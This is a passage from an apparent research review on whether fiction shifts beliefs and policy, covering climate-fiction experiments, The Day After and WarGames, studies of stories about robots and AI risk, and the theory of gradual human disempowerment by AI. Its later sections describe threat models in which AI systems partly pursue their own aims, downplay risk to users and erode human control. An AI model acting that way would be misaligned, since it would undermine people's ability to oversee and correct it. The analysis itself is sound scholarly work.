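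Choi and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of length directly, finding that longer environmental messages influenced behavioural outcomes more than shorter ones. This supports Schneider-Mayerson's argument, but a comparison of short and long campaign messages is weak evidence about how the effects of short stories and novels differ. Rahmani and colleagues pooled everything from short videos to feature films, but compared them by setting, topic and purpose rather than length. No experiment described here randomly assigned people to read a complete climate novel.

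Experimental conditions also tend to favour the story, and Rahmani and colleagues' results suggest by how much. They found larger effects where researchers had more control over the audience:

| Setting | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| Online | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.57 |
| Field | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |

The studies differed in other ways, such as topic and country, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. But if ordinary conditions cut a story's effect to a third, a novel read under those conditions would have to be three times as persuasive as a short story to match the short story's laboratory result. The novel's effect could therefore be smaller than that result.

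### Would repetition do more?

Most of the evidence on climate messages comes from people who received a message once, so Rode and colleagues limit their pessimistic conclusion to one-time messages. Brosch says in Sustainability Online's *Emotion can be more effective than scientific information in promoting climate action* that repeated exposure is known to strengthen the impact of messages. The studies he and Herberz reviewed mainly used single exposures, so their results do not show whether this is true.

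How much repetition helps depends on how quickly each story's effect fades. Suppose that every story adds the same amount, *e*, and that a share *s* of the total effect survives until the next story. After many stories, the effect just after reading one would settle at:

*e* ÷ (1 − *s*)

The table assumes that each story adds 0.2 and that the effect halves every week. The first number is close to what experiments have found, but neither is a measurement.

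| Time between stories | Share that survives | Effect just after a story | Effect just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Four weeks | 6% | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| One year | Almost none | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Under these assumptions, a weekly story would double the effect and keep it from disappearing, while a monthly story would have barely more effect than a single story. If the effect took four weeks to halve, however, a monthly story would be enough to reach 0.40. The value of repetition therefore depends on how fast the effect fades, but more than half of the studies in Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis measured effects only once, right after the story.

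Few people come across climate stories even once a month without looking for them. The Norman Lear Center searched television and film scripts and found a climate keyword in 2.8% of them. At that rate, someone who watched one randomly chosen episode a day would hear a keyword about every five weeks, and an episode can include a keyword without telling a climate story. People who read one climate novel after another get much more repetition, but they are probably already concerned about climate change.

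The assumption that every story adds the same amount is also generous. A second story about drought may add less than the first because readers already know the information in it. But repetition could also have effects that this calculation leaves out. For example, a novel might lead someone to notice climate news they would previously have skipped.

An experiment could test repetition by randomly assigning people to read one climate story or four over several weeks, then questioning everyone again a month after the last story. The one-story group should also read three unrelated stories, so that both groups spend the same time reading. Testing a whole novel is harder because many people would not finish it. Researchers would have to include those people when comparing the groups, since readers who finish a climate novel are likely to be the ones who were already interested in the climate.

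## Influence that tests on individual readers cannot detect

Experiments on climate fiction measure a story's average effect on the people who read or watch it. A book with almost no average effect could still influence events through conversation, through a few powerful readers, or through words and images that other people pick up later.

Conversation is the most ordinary of these routes. Almost half of the readers in Schneider-Mayerson's first survey had discussed their book with friends or family, and an experiment that surveys only readers would miss any effect on the people they talked to. But that extra effect is probably small if the readers barely change. Suppose a novel moves its readers by 0.2 standard deviations, half of them tell two friends each, and each friend moves a quarter as far. The conversations then add only 0.05 standard deviations per reader. They would add more if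 some of the readers were teachers or journalists with large audiences.

An average also gives every reader the same weight. If a novel changes the mind of only one of its 100,000 readers, its average effect is practically zero, but it may still affect the budget if that reader is a finance minister.

Finally, people can use a story's words without having read or seen it. When President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile defence system in space in 1983, the press called it "Star Wars", according to Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023). A survey of the first *Star Wars* audiences in 1977 could not have detected this, because the plan did not exist yet. A later experiment would not help much either, since the control group would also know the name. But the fact that the name was widely used doesn't show that it changed anyone's opinion of the plan.

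### Is persuasion the wrong test?

Some novelists object to judging fiction by its effects. The climate journalist Emma Pattee interviewed several for Literary Hub. Omar El Akkad, who wrote *American War*, called it "insidious" to treat art as a problem to be solved, and saw no sense in looking for the perfect climate novel that would change people's minds. Karen Russell said a story she used to broadcast her politics could sound like a bad opinion piece. Jenny Offill put her call to action on a website outside her novel *Weather*, so that readers could stop at the book if it was enough for them.

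Other novelists do want to persuade. Genevieve Hilton, co-author of *Fairhaven*, calls it "a book with a mission" in Harvard Magazine's *How Stories Help Us Cope with Climate Change*. But in the same article, Megha Majumdar, whose novel *A Guardian and a Thief* is set in a near-future Kolkata short of food, says she doesn't think fiction has an obligation to do anything.

Schneider-Mayerson, whom Pattee quotes, replies that anyone who says climate stories will help solve climate change is making an empirical claim. This is right, but it doesn't apply to Majumdar, who promises no social benefit. Hilton and the organisers of the Climate Fiction Prize do expect one, so evidence can count for or against them. Evidence can also count for or against the claim that fiction works indirectly. El Akkad told Pattee that he is "shouting" partly so that later writers can speak more quietly. A study of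 those writers might test that, though a survey of his readers could not.

In *Climate Change Literacy*, Hoydis, Bartosch and Gurr make a more detailed case against judging literature by changes in behaviour. They reject two assumptions: that people who learn facts from a novel will act on them (the "cognitive fallacy"), and that the right amount of fear or hope will produce action (the "sentimental fallacy"). In their view, both leave out what literature does best, which is to preserve ambiguity and complexity. A novel can show how climate change is connected to money, power and inequality, and careful readers learn to notice how people talk about the subject, question their own sympathies, and think about whole systems. They suggest that such reading can itself be an important form of climate action.

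Their criticism of the two fallacies fits the experiments, in which neither knowledge nor emotion reliably led to action. But calling reading a form of action settles by definition a question that other researchers are trying to answer empirically. Whether interpreting novels deepens people's understanding of climate change is also an empirical question.

There is a little evidence for such influence. Lahtinen and Löytty report that *Memory of Water* helped the Finnish students who read it to imagine climate change as a problem for society, whereas Finnish schools mostly teach it as a natural phenomenon. A questionnaire about worry would have missed this, and the novel might even have scored as a failure, because many students found a dictatorship in Scandinavia so implausible that the book seemed to make them less afraid. One class had already studied the novel without connecting it to the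 environmental crisis, which supports Hoydis and colleagues' view that much depends on how teachers use a book.

### *The Day After* and its audience

Two American films from 1983 provide better evidence of indirect influence than any climate novel discussed here, because President Reagan watched both and kept a diary.

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, aired on ABC on November 20, 1983. About 100 million people watched it, according to *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons sent out kits for viewing parties and hoped the film would bring them many recruits, while supporters of nuclear deterrence feared it would cause mass panic. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar", because Reagan's officials had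 suggested that Americans could easily survive a nuclear war.

*The Day After* had less effect than people had expected. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They found that the film did not transform Americans' views of nuclear war or weapons. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The only surprise was that the film helped Reagan.

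The White House had tried to bring that about. Two days before the broadcast, Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and said "we're going to take it over" and present it as a reason to continue existing policy. Secretary of State George Shultz made that case on ABC right after the film. His interview may have contributed to the rise in support for Reagan, if viewers saw it before the researchers telephoned.

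These surveys could have missed some of the film's influence. The first calls came after weeks of publicity, which may already have changed some opinions, and the last came before viewers had talked about the film at work. Support for a freeze also had little room to grow, since as many as eight in ten Americans had supported one in 1982. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They asked about different outcomes, including how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. They write that reports of the opinion polls gave the wrong impression of the film's impact.

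Overpeck agrees that the film had little effect on public opinion about a freeze, but argues that it moved people to act. More than 500 attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, one of the places destroyed in the film. Six months later, a high school student said that nuclear weapons would be a major factor in their first vote, partly because of the film. Another student called the film a flop. The vigil is weak evidence of the film's own effect, because freeze groups had planned events around the broadcast, and the movement had already brought hundreds of thousands of people onto the streets of New York in 1982.

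### *The Day After* and President Reagan

Reagan had watched a tape of the film at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on October 10. In that day's *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983), he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". This is stronger evidence than most testimony about the influence of fiction, because he wrote it within hours and for himself.

Others have since made much larger claims. JoBlo's *Did 1983's The Day After prevent a nuclear war?* quotes Meyer as saying that the film changed Reagan's mind and led him to sign a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. The subtitle of a book by the media scholar David Craig, discussed in GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023), credits the film with helping to end the Cold War. In *As nuclear tensions spread worldwide, Reagan's lessons are more relevant than ever* (Daniels, 2026), the actor Jeff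 Daniels, who plays Reagan in a new film, writes that *The Day After* shifted Reagan's view of whether nuclear war was winnable.

But Reagan had said almost exactly that in an April 1982 address (Reagan Library, 1982), eighteen months before he saw the film. He may have felt it more deeply afterwards, but his diary records no change of mind. He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. The United States went on to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

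Several other events could explain why Reagan later sought agreements with the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes how he learned about nuclear command procedures in 1981, and his diary mentions another briefing in the week of the broadcast.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan flies on the airborne command post for a nuclear war and receives a briefing |
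| April 1982 | He says publicly that nobody can win a nuclear war |
| September 1983 | The Soviet air force shoots down a Korean airliner |
| October 10, 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| Early November 1983 | The Soviet military nearly mistakes a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack |
| November 18, 1983 | A briefing on the American plan for nuclear war is "a most sobering experience" for Reagan |
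| November 20, 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film |
| October 1986 | Reagan meets the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik |

In his November 18 entry, Reagan also wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that the United States ought to reassure them, and that he and Shultz had discussed new channels for doing so. The film may have contributed to this view, but he did not connect the two.

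Reagan seems to have reacted much as other committed viewers did. Overpeck describes two families interviewed about the film on a television news programme. The Bartons supported a freeze and the Levys supported deterrence, and the film left each family more convinced of its existing view.

### *WarGames* and a computer security directive

The influence of *WarGames* is easier to trace. In this thriller, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) reconstructed what happened after Reagan saw it. The steps below come from his account, except for the date of the meeting, which comes from MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*.

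1. Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983.
2. At a White House meeting on June 8, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen.
3. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".
4. Government agencies exchanged memos and carried out studies.
5. Fifteen months after the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government communications and computers.

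*WarGames* prompted Reagan to ask a question, without having to persuade him of anything. He had a general who could find out the answer, which was available because experts had worried about the problem for years. The film therefore brought an old warning to someone with the power to act on it. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, the computer security expert Willis Ware had raised the problem in 1967, and he assured the screenwriters that the risks in their story were real.

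It is less certain that the directive depended on the film. In October 1983 an official of the GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, testified that federal information security policy was inadequate and that the guidance needed revising. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens by citing rapid advances in microelectronics.

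The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is the twelve-page text of a directive with nearly the same title, dated September 1, 1983 in the agency's archive. If that date is right, a draft existed less than three months after Reagan asked his question. Either his question led to a draft very quickly, or officials were already working on a directive before he saw the film. Government records from the spring of 1983 might show which.

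Repetition of the story should add little to our confidence in it, because BRG and West Point's Modern War Institute both rely on Kaplan, and MEL Magazine cites his book for Reagan's question to Vessey. The film very probably led Reagan to ask the question, and the question probably sped up the directive, but the government might well have adopted a similar policy without it.

### Is there a climate novel with a comparable record?

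*The Ministry for the Future* is an obvious candidate for this kind of influence, because it is about an international agency and describes policies governments could adopt. But Pattee offers only an anecdote about it, and the anecdote counts against such influence. She often meets people who want to talk about Robinson's vision but shy away when she mentions that her family is struggling with the idea of giving up flying.

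Evidence comparable with that on *WarGames* would be a dated record of an official who read the novel, asked about something in it, and then made or changed a decision. Pattee cites no such record. Praise for the novel, even from powerful people, would not be comparable.

Lahtinen and Löytty write that Anna Sewell's *Black Beauty* (1877) had a historical impact on animal welfare, and that people in Britain gave up a kind of bridle that hurt horses. Many Finns credit Yrjö Kokko's 1950 novel about the whooper swan with saving the bird from extinction. Lahtinen and Löytty attribute the book's success partly to its timing, since the swan was familiar from Finnish folklore and patriotic poetry, and saving it came to symbolise the country's recovery from the Second World War. An experiment that gave the book to students today could not recreate those conditions.

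Both books were also about a harm that people could see and knew how to stop. Someone can take a painful bridle off a horse or stop shooting swans, but no single decision can end climate change. Saying that a book is "credited with" an effect is also a weaker claim than the *WarGames* record supports, because it gives little information about who read the book and what they did next.

### What success stories can and cannot show

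One well-documented case is enough to show that fiction can influence policy, and it can also suggest when such influence is likely. *WarGames* raised a specific question that experts could answer, and President Reagan, who saw the film, could order them to answer it.

Such cases can't show how often fiction has this kind of influence, because people hear about them only when something happened. Suppose that 10,000 novels and films deal with public problems, and one in a thousand contributes to a new policy. That would produce ten success stories, but so would 1,000 works with a success rate of one in a hundred. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to count the failures, which leave almost no record because officials don't write down that they read a novel and did nothing about it.

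The people who tell these stories often have a motive to believe them. Meyer directed *The Day After*, and Daniels wrote about the power of cinema while promoting his own film.

A story and a policy can also share a cause. ABC developed *The Day After* once an executive had seen *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear power plant, and broadcast it when millions of Americans were already worried about war. Overpeck concludes that the nuclear debate shaped the film more than the reverse. Similarly, Pattee thinks climate fiction is growing because people already care about the climate.

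Historians could reduce the selection problem by starting with a list of works instead of a list of successes. For example, they could take every film that Reagan watched at Camp David and search his diary and his staff's papers for any question or decision that followed. They would probably find nothing for most of the films, but they would get a rough estimate of how often films influenced one unusually powerful viewer. They could also find influence that a film's makers never intended, which people who collect success stories have little reason to look for. *The Day After* would count, since its director wanted to call the president a liar and the film ended up helping him.

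## What studies of stories about AI have found

Researchers have studied stories about AI much less than stories about climate change. The few experiments that used fiction were about robots, and measured whether people found a robot eerie or would use one. Since 2024, larger experiments have measured belief in an AI catastrophe, but their participants read headlines or articles, not stories. Nobody seems to have published a test of a story in which people slowly lose influence to AI.

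### People who watch a lot of science fiction

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using film images to scare the public. According to their account in Good Authority, Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and series they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views.

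Neither the phrase nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the most devoted viewers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first.

The link between viewing and opposition could arise because people who distrust military technology may enjoy films about it going wrong. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because Young and Carpenter varied the order of the questions. It suggests that fans draw on films when reminded of them. But an effect that appears in one subgroup and not in the whole sample is often due to chance, and their article gives no effect size.

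In other surveys, people who watched more science fiction were more favourable to technology. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports preliminary findings that people who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots, and that *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E* contributed to the pattern. Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, surveyed 1,015 Americans and found that those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. The robots in *Moon* and *Wall-E* are friendly, so a film's content may matter more than its genre. The link between robot films and attitudes may also arise because people who already like robots choose such films.

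People who have not seen any AI films are also hard to find. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also describes a British survey by Cave and colleagues, in which most of eight common narratives about AI drew more concern than excitement. The British survey shows how people react to a narrative, but not whether it changed their opinion.

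### Experiments with stories about robots

Mara and Appel's *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015) tested whether a story could reduce the "uncanny valley" effect, the unease people tend to feel about a robot that looks almost but not quite human. Before 75 people met Telenoid, a humanlike robot, some read a short story about it, some read a factual leaflet and some read nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), those who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than both other groups did.

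Unlike most climate fiction experiments, this one included a group that read facts about the same subject. Neither summary gives an effect size, but with about 25 people in each group, a difference between two groups has to be nearly 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The measured effect was therefore probably at least medium-sized, though it may be an overestimate.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends his service robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students then answered questions on five-point scales about robots that care for the elderly, and answered the same questions again about two weeks later.

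| Effect of *Robot & Frank*, in points | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Having a clear idea of what such robots do | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Willingness to use one | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |

The first effect was larger than one standard deviation and hardly faded. This is not surprising, because one of the statements was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and the students had just watched a robot do such chores for an hour and a half. The two films were equally absorbing (5.18 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale), so the difference must have come from what *Robot & Frank* showed.

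The estimated effect on willingness to use a robot was too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Appel and colleagues instead emphasise an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, and students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their lives and principles. Those who felt this were more willing to use one. But the film had little overall effect on that sense of fit. In their analysis, it strengthened the sense of fit by 0.38 points through clarity and weakened it by 0.30 points in other ways, a net gain of 0.08. Two weeks later, the two effects cancelled out completely. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a new technology better can also put people off it.

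*Robot & Frank* therefore made a technology easier to picture without noticeably changing people's attitudes toward it. Both experiments used a benign robot, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story in which technology is the dangerous result of human arrogance might have a more negative effect. They also cite research by Rapp and colleagues, which found that readers used claims from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used claims from a more ordinary one. If the same is true of stories about AI, a novel set in an office next year may teach readers more than one set in a distant galaxy.

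### Headlines about an AI catastrophe

The largest experiments on messages about AI risk used news-style text, not fiction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not vary between groups.

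The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's answers. "Could cause" refers to a question about how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the *p* values upwards because they tested many hypotheses.

| Outcome | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
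| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A few headlines raised the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the standard deviation was about 1, as is common on such scales, *d* was about 0.25, compared with an average of 0.08 for climate messages. The effect may be larger because people have fewer settled opinions about AI than about the climate. But on the ten-point scale, the increase was about half as large relative to its length, and it was not significant after the adjustment.

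The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where participants' ratings of the impact of these harms fell by 0.42. But the same headlines seemed, if anything, to make the harms look more likely, and the larger third experiment found neither effect. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

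Hoes and Gilardi took these measurements right after participants read the headlines, so their results can't show whether the change lasted a day. They also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on beliefs about what AI will do.

### Longer warnings, in print and in person

People who read longer warnings also changed some of their views, though the evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing the same people before and after they read. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three non-fiction articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, the participants viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

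Hou and colleagues report the strength of evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there was a change than if there was none. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The safety testing result is less secure than its Bayes factor suggests, because the questions were different before and after, and people may have found the second set harder to agree with. The question about society was the same both times.

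The result most relevant to AI fiction concerns whether people believed humans could lose control of AI, for example by becoming unable to turn it off. The evidence did not clearly favour either a change or no change in this belief. There was evidence against any change in whether people expected AI to replace human workers.

Their main experiment, with 718 other participants, compared neutral articles that described AI in human terms, such as "how they think", with versions that avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference. Readers of the Doomsday packet seem to have responded to the dangers it described, so a writer probably can't change readers' views of AI just by describing it as if it had a mind.

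*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

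| How much people already knew about the argument | People | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven wide ranges, such as 40–60%, and 61% of them chose the same range before and after the talk. There was no control group or follow-up, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The audience had chosen to come, and its median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the questions differed slightly.

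Still, the pattern in the table is plausible, because people who have already heard an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. The same may be true of readers of AI fiction. But the question combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers can't show whether anyone became more worried about losing influence gradually.

Effects look larger when researchers ask people whether a message changed them. In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes of educational material, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These answers deserve little weight because people can overstate how much a message changed them, as viewers of *The Age of Stupid* may have done.

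### Jobs, relationships and near dates

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is the wrong subject for a warning about AI, because people become more concerned when they hear about harms closer to their own lives, such as losing work, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. Most of the team work for advocacy or campaign organisations, but their argument fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

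Making a threat feel closer in time may not make readers more alarmed, though. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Menon and Zhang gave randomly chosen groups of Americans short texts with different dates for the arrival of AI that threatens jobs. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was far off. Reading any of the texts modestly increased concern about unemployment but hardly changed policy preferences.

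This directly tested construal level theory's prediction about distance in time, and the prediction failed. But a sentence with a date in it is a weak way to make something feel close, and a novel could do it better. AI has also advanced a lot since March 2024, so a near date might be more believable now.

Wording can affect support for policy. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) asked a nationally representative sample about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read a text presenting AI as social progress were more supportive of AI than those who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. But each text told readers fairly directly what to think of AI, which most novels do not.

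### No test of a story about slow loss of influence

The table sorts the main studies by what they measured and whether they used fiction.

| Outcome | Fiction | Headlines, articles, short texts and talks |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about robots, or willingness to use them | Mara and Appel; Appel and colleagues | A leaflet, in Mara and Appel's experiment |
| Support for a policy or a ban | Young and Carpenter, in a survey of viewers | Bingaman and colleagues; UC Merced |
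| Belief in a particular risk | None | Hoes and Gilardi; Hou and colleagues; Kestin and Soares; UC Merced |

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to a story about AI risk and then measured whether it increased their belief in the risk, let alone asked them again weeks later. That is the evidence that would matter most to anyone hoping a novel will raise concern about AI.

The closest thing to such an experiment is a very small test described in the LessWrong post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*. In it, 42 people estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being the American president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. With about 21 people in each group, only a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more would be statistically significant. The scenario also involved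 a sudden crisis with a rival country rather than gradual disempowerment.

A documentary would be easier to study than a novel because it takes less than two hours to watch. *The AI Doc* opened in American cinemas in March 2026, and the Center for Humane Technology's page for the film invites viewers to download a discussion guide and join a campaign. Researchers could count how many people did either, but there seems to be no study yet of the film's effect on its audience.

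The closest evidence on gradual loss of influence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), in which people read short scenarios where officials either did the work themselves or used AI. People trusted the government more when the scenario stressed the benefits of AI in routine tasks. They trusted it less when the scenario stressed that the government would depend on AI, that citizens would find the AI's decisions hard to contest, or that its work would be hard to assess. Each of these three versions also raised people's sense of losing control, from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

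People can evidently feel a loss of control without a villain or a disaster, even when the AI is doing useful work. But the participants were reacting to an arrangement that the researchers had described to them. They might have felt uneasy about it without thinking that it would happen, or that many such arrangements could add up to a permanent loss of influence. A novel about gradual disempowerment would have to persuade readers of both. There is no direct test of whether a novel could do this, so predictions have to rest on analogy, mainly with climate fiction.

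## What the climate results predict for fiction about gradual AI disempowerment

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that governments and companies serve people because they have always needed human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can stop working, paying or obeying, which gives them some influence even over leaders who don't care about them. If AI systems could do the same jobs better or more cheaply, institutions would need people less, and that influence would shrink.

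Kulveit and colleagues describe the process in three parts of society:

- The economy: a company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that does not, so each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. People lose their wages, and also their part in deciding what companies do.
- Culture: AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, and even keep them company. In the past, a way of life that left its followers unable to support themselves tended to die out. That check weakens once nobody depends on human work.
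- The state: a government that lives on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them content. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies, and uses AI to draft laws and run agencies, has less of one, even if it still holds elections.

Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to reverse. For example, voters could in principle tax AI companies and share out the money, but they would have to do it through a government that depends on those companies, after learning about the issue mostly from AI.

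In this account, things go wrong through a long series of reasonable decisions, without any AI system having to want power or plan anything. A reader would find no single moment when things went wrong.

### Would everyone lose influence?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a serious objection to the idea that all humans would gradually lose power. People who no longer earn wages can still own things. If AI systems earn no wages either, all the income from their work goes to the owners of capital, who are human. As customers, those owners would also decide which AI-made culture succeeds. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would have strong reasons not to lose control, and there are few enough of them to coordinate. Davidson therefore expects a small group to end up with extreme power. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe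 caused by AI with the wrong goals are each about ten times as likely as all humans losing power even after developers learn to make AI reliably do what people want.

The objection depends on property rights surviving the change. Raymond D (2025), one of Kulveit's co-authors, writes in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a list of research projects, that he does not expect such foundations to hold by default and that many existing models assume they will. Nobody can settle this with evidence yet. Most readers would lose influence either way. The difference still matters to anyone measuring a novel's effect, because a reader who finishes it afraid of a few very rich owners has understood a real danger, but not the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

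### Stories without a takeover

The best-known story of this kind is Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live alone in underground cells while a global Machine meets all their needs. Most of them welcome this. They have forgotten that humans built the Machine, and they put its needs before their own. Daniel Solove, who writes about privacy law on the blog TeachPrivacy, thinks the story captures many of today's problems with AI, and quotes its line "we cannot make it do our will now".

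Forster still ended his story of slow decline suddenly, with the Machine breaking down. A reader could conclude that the danger of depending on machines is that they might fail, whereas in gradual disempowerment the machines keep working.

Davidson sketches the most convincing version of the theory he could construct, a scenario with no breakdown. About twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs of countries. Businesses gain an advantage by using AI that partly pursues aims of its own, and people come to think this is fine. Most people prefer AI systems that play down the risk, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. A minority sees what is happening but has to use the same systems to keep its share of the economy, and that share keeps shrinking.

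This scenario has conflict and self-deception in it, which a novelist can use. It has no scene comparable to the flooding of Manhattan.

### Five predictions

The table gives five predictions for a novel or story about gradual disempowerment, based on the research on climate fiction. The confidence levels are judgements that account for the differences discussed below between the two subjects.

| Prediction | Finding behind it | Confidence |
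|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI rises slightly right after reading | Two climate short stories had small effects on worry | High |
| The rise shrinks within weeks unless something reinforces it | The effects of those stories were not significant a month later, and most other follow-ups also found a decline | High |
| Most readers are worried about AI before they start | 72% of climate fiction readers were concerned, against 57% of a comparison sample | Moderate |
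| Some readers take a lesson the author did not intend | *The Water Knife* left some readers afraid of climate migrants | High, but nobody can say how many |
| Readers do more if the story shows people changing an outcome together | A story about a citizens' march raised donations, though not emails to Congress | Moderate for donations, low for anything harder |

Climate research offers little guidance on whether fiction will lead readers to believe in gradual disempowerment itself, because almost everyone had heard of climate change before reading a story about it.

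### A small rise in worry, and how long it lasts

Nonfiction messages about AI produce small immediate effects. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a three-paragraph statement, attributed to a politician, warning that AI and automation would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions. The warning raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. If opinions follow a bell curve, that is an effect of about 0.19 standard deviations, similar to the quarter of a standard deviation by which headlines about an AI catastrophe raised belief in one.

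A story that frightened readers about AI would probably do about as well. It is less clear whether the story would also convince them of a gradual loss of influence, since articles about catastrophic AI risks did not clearly change people's belief that humans could lose control. But stories can have large effects on beliefs close to their plots, as the march story did.

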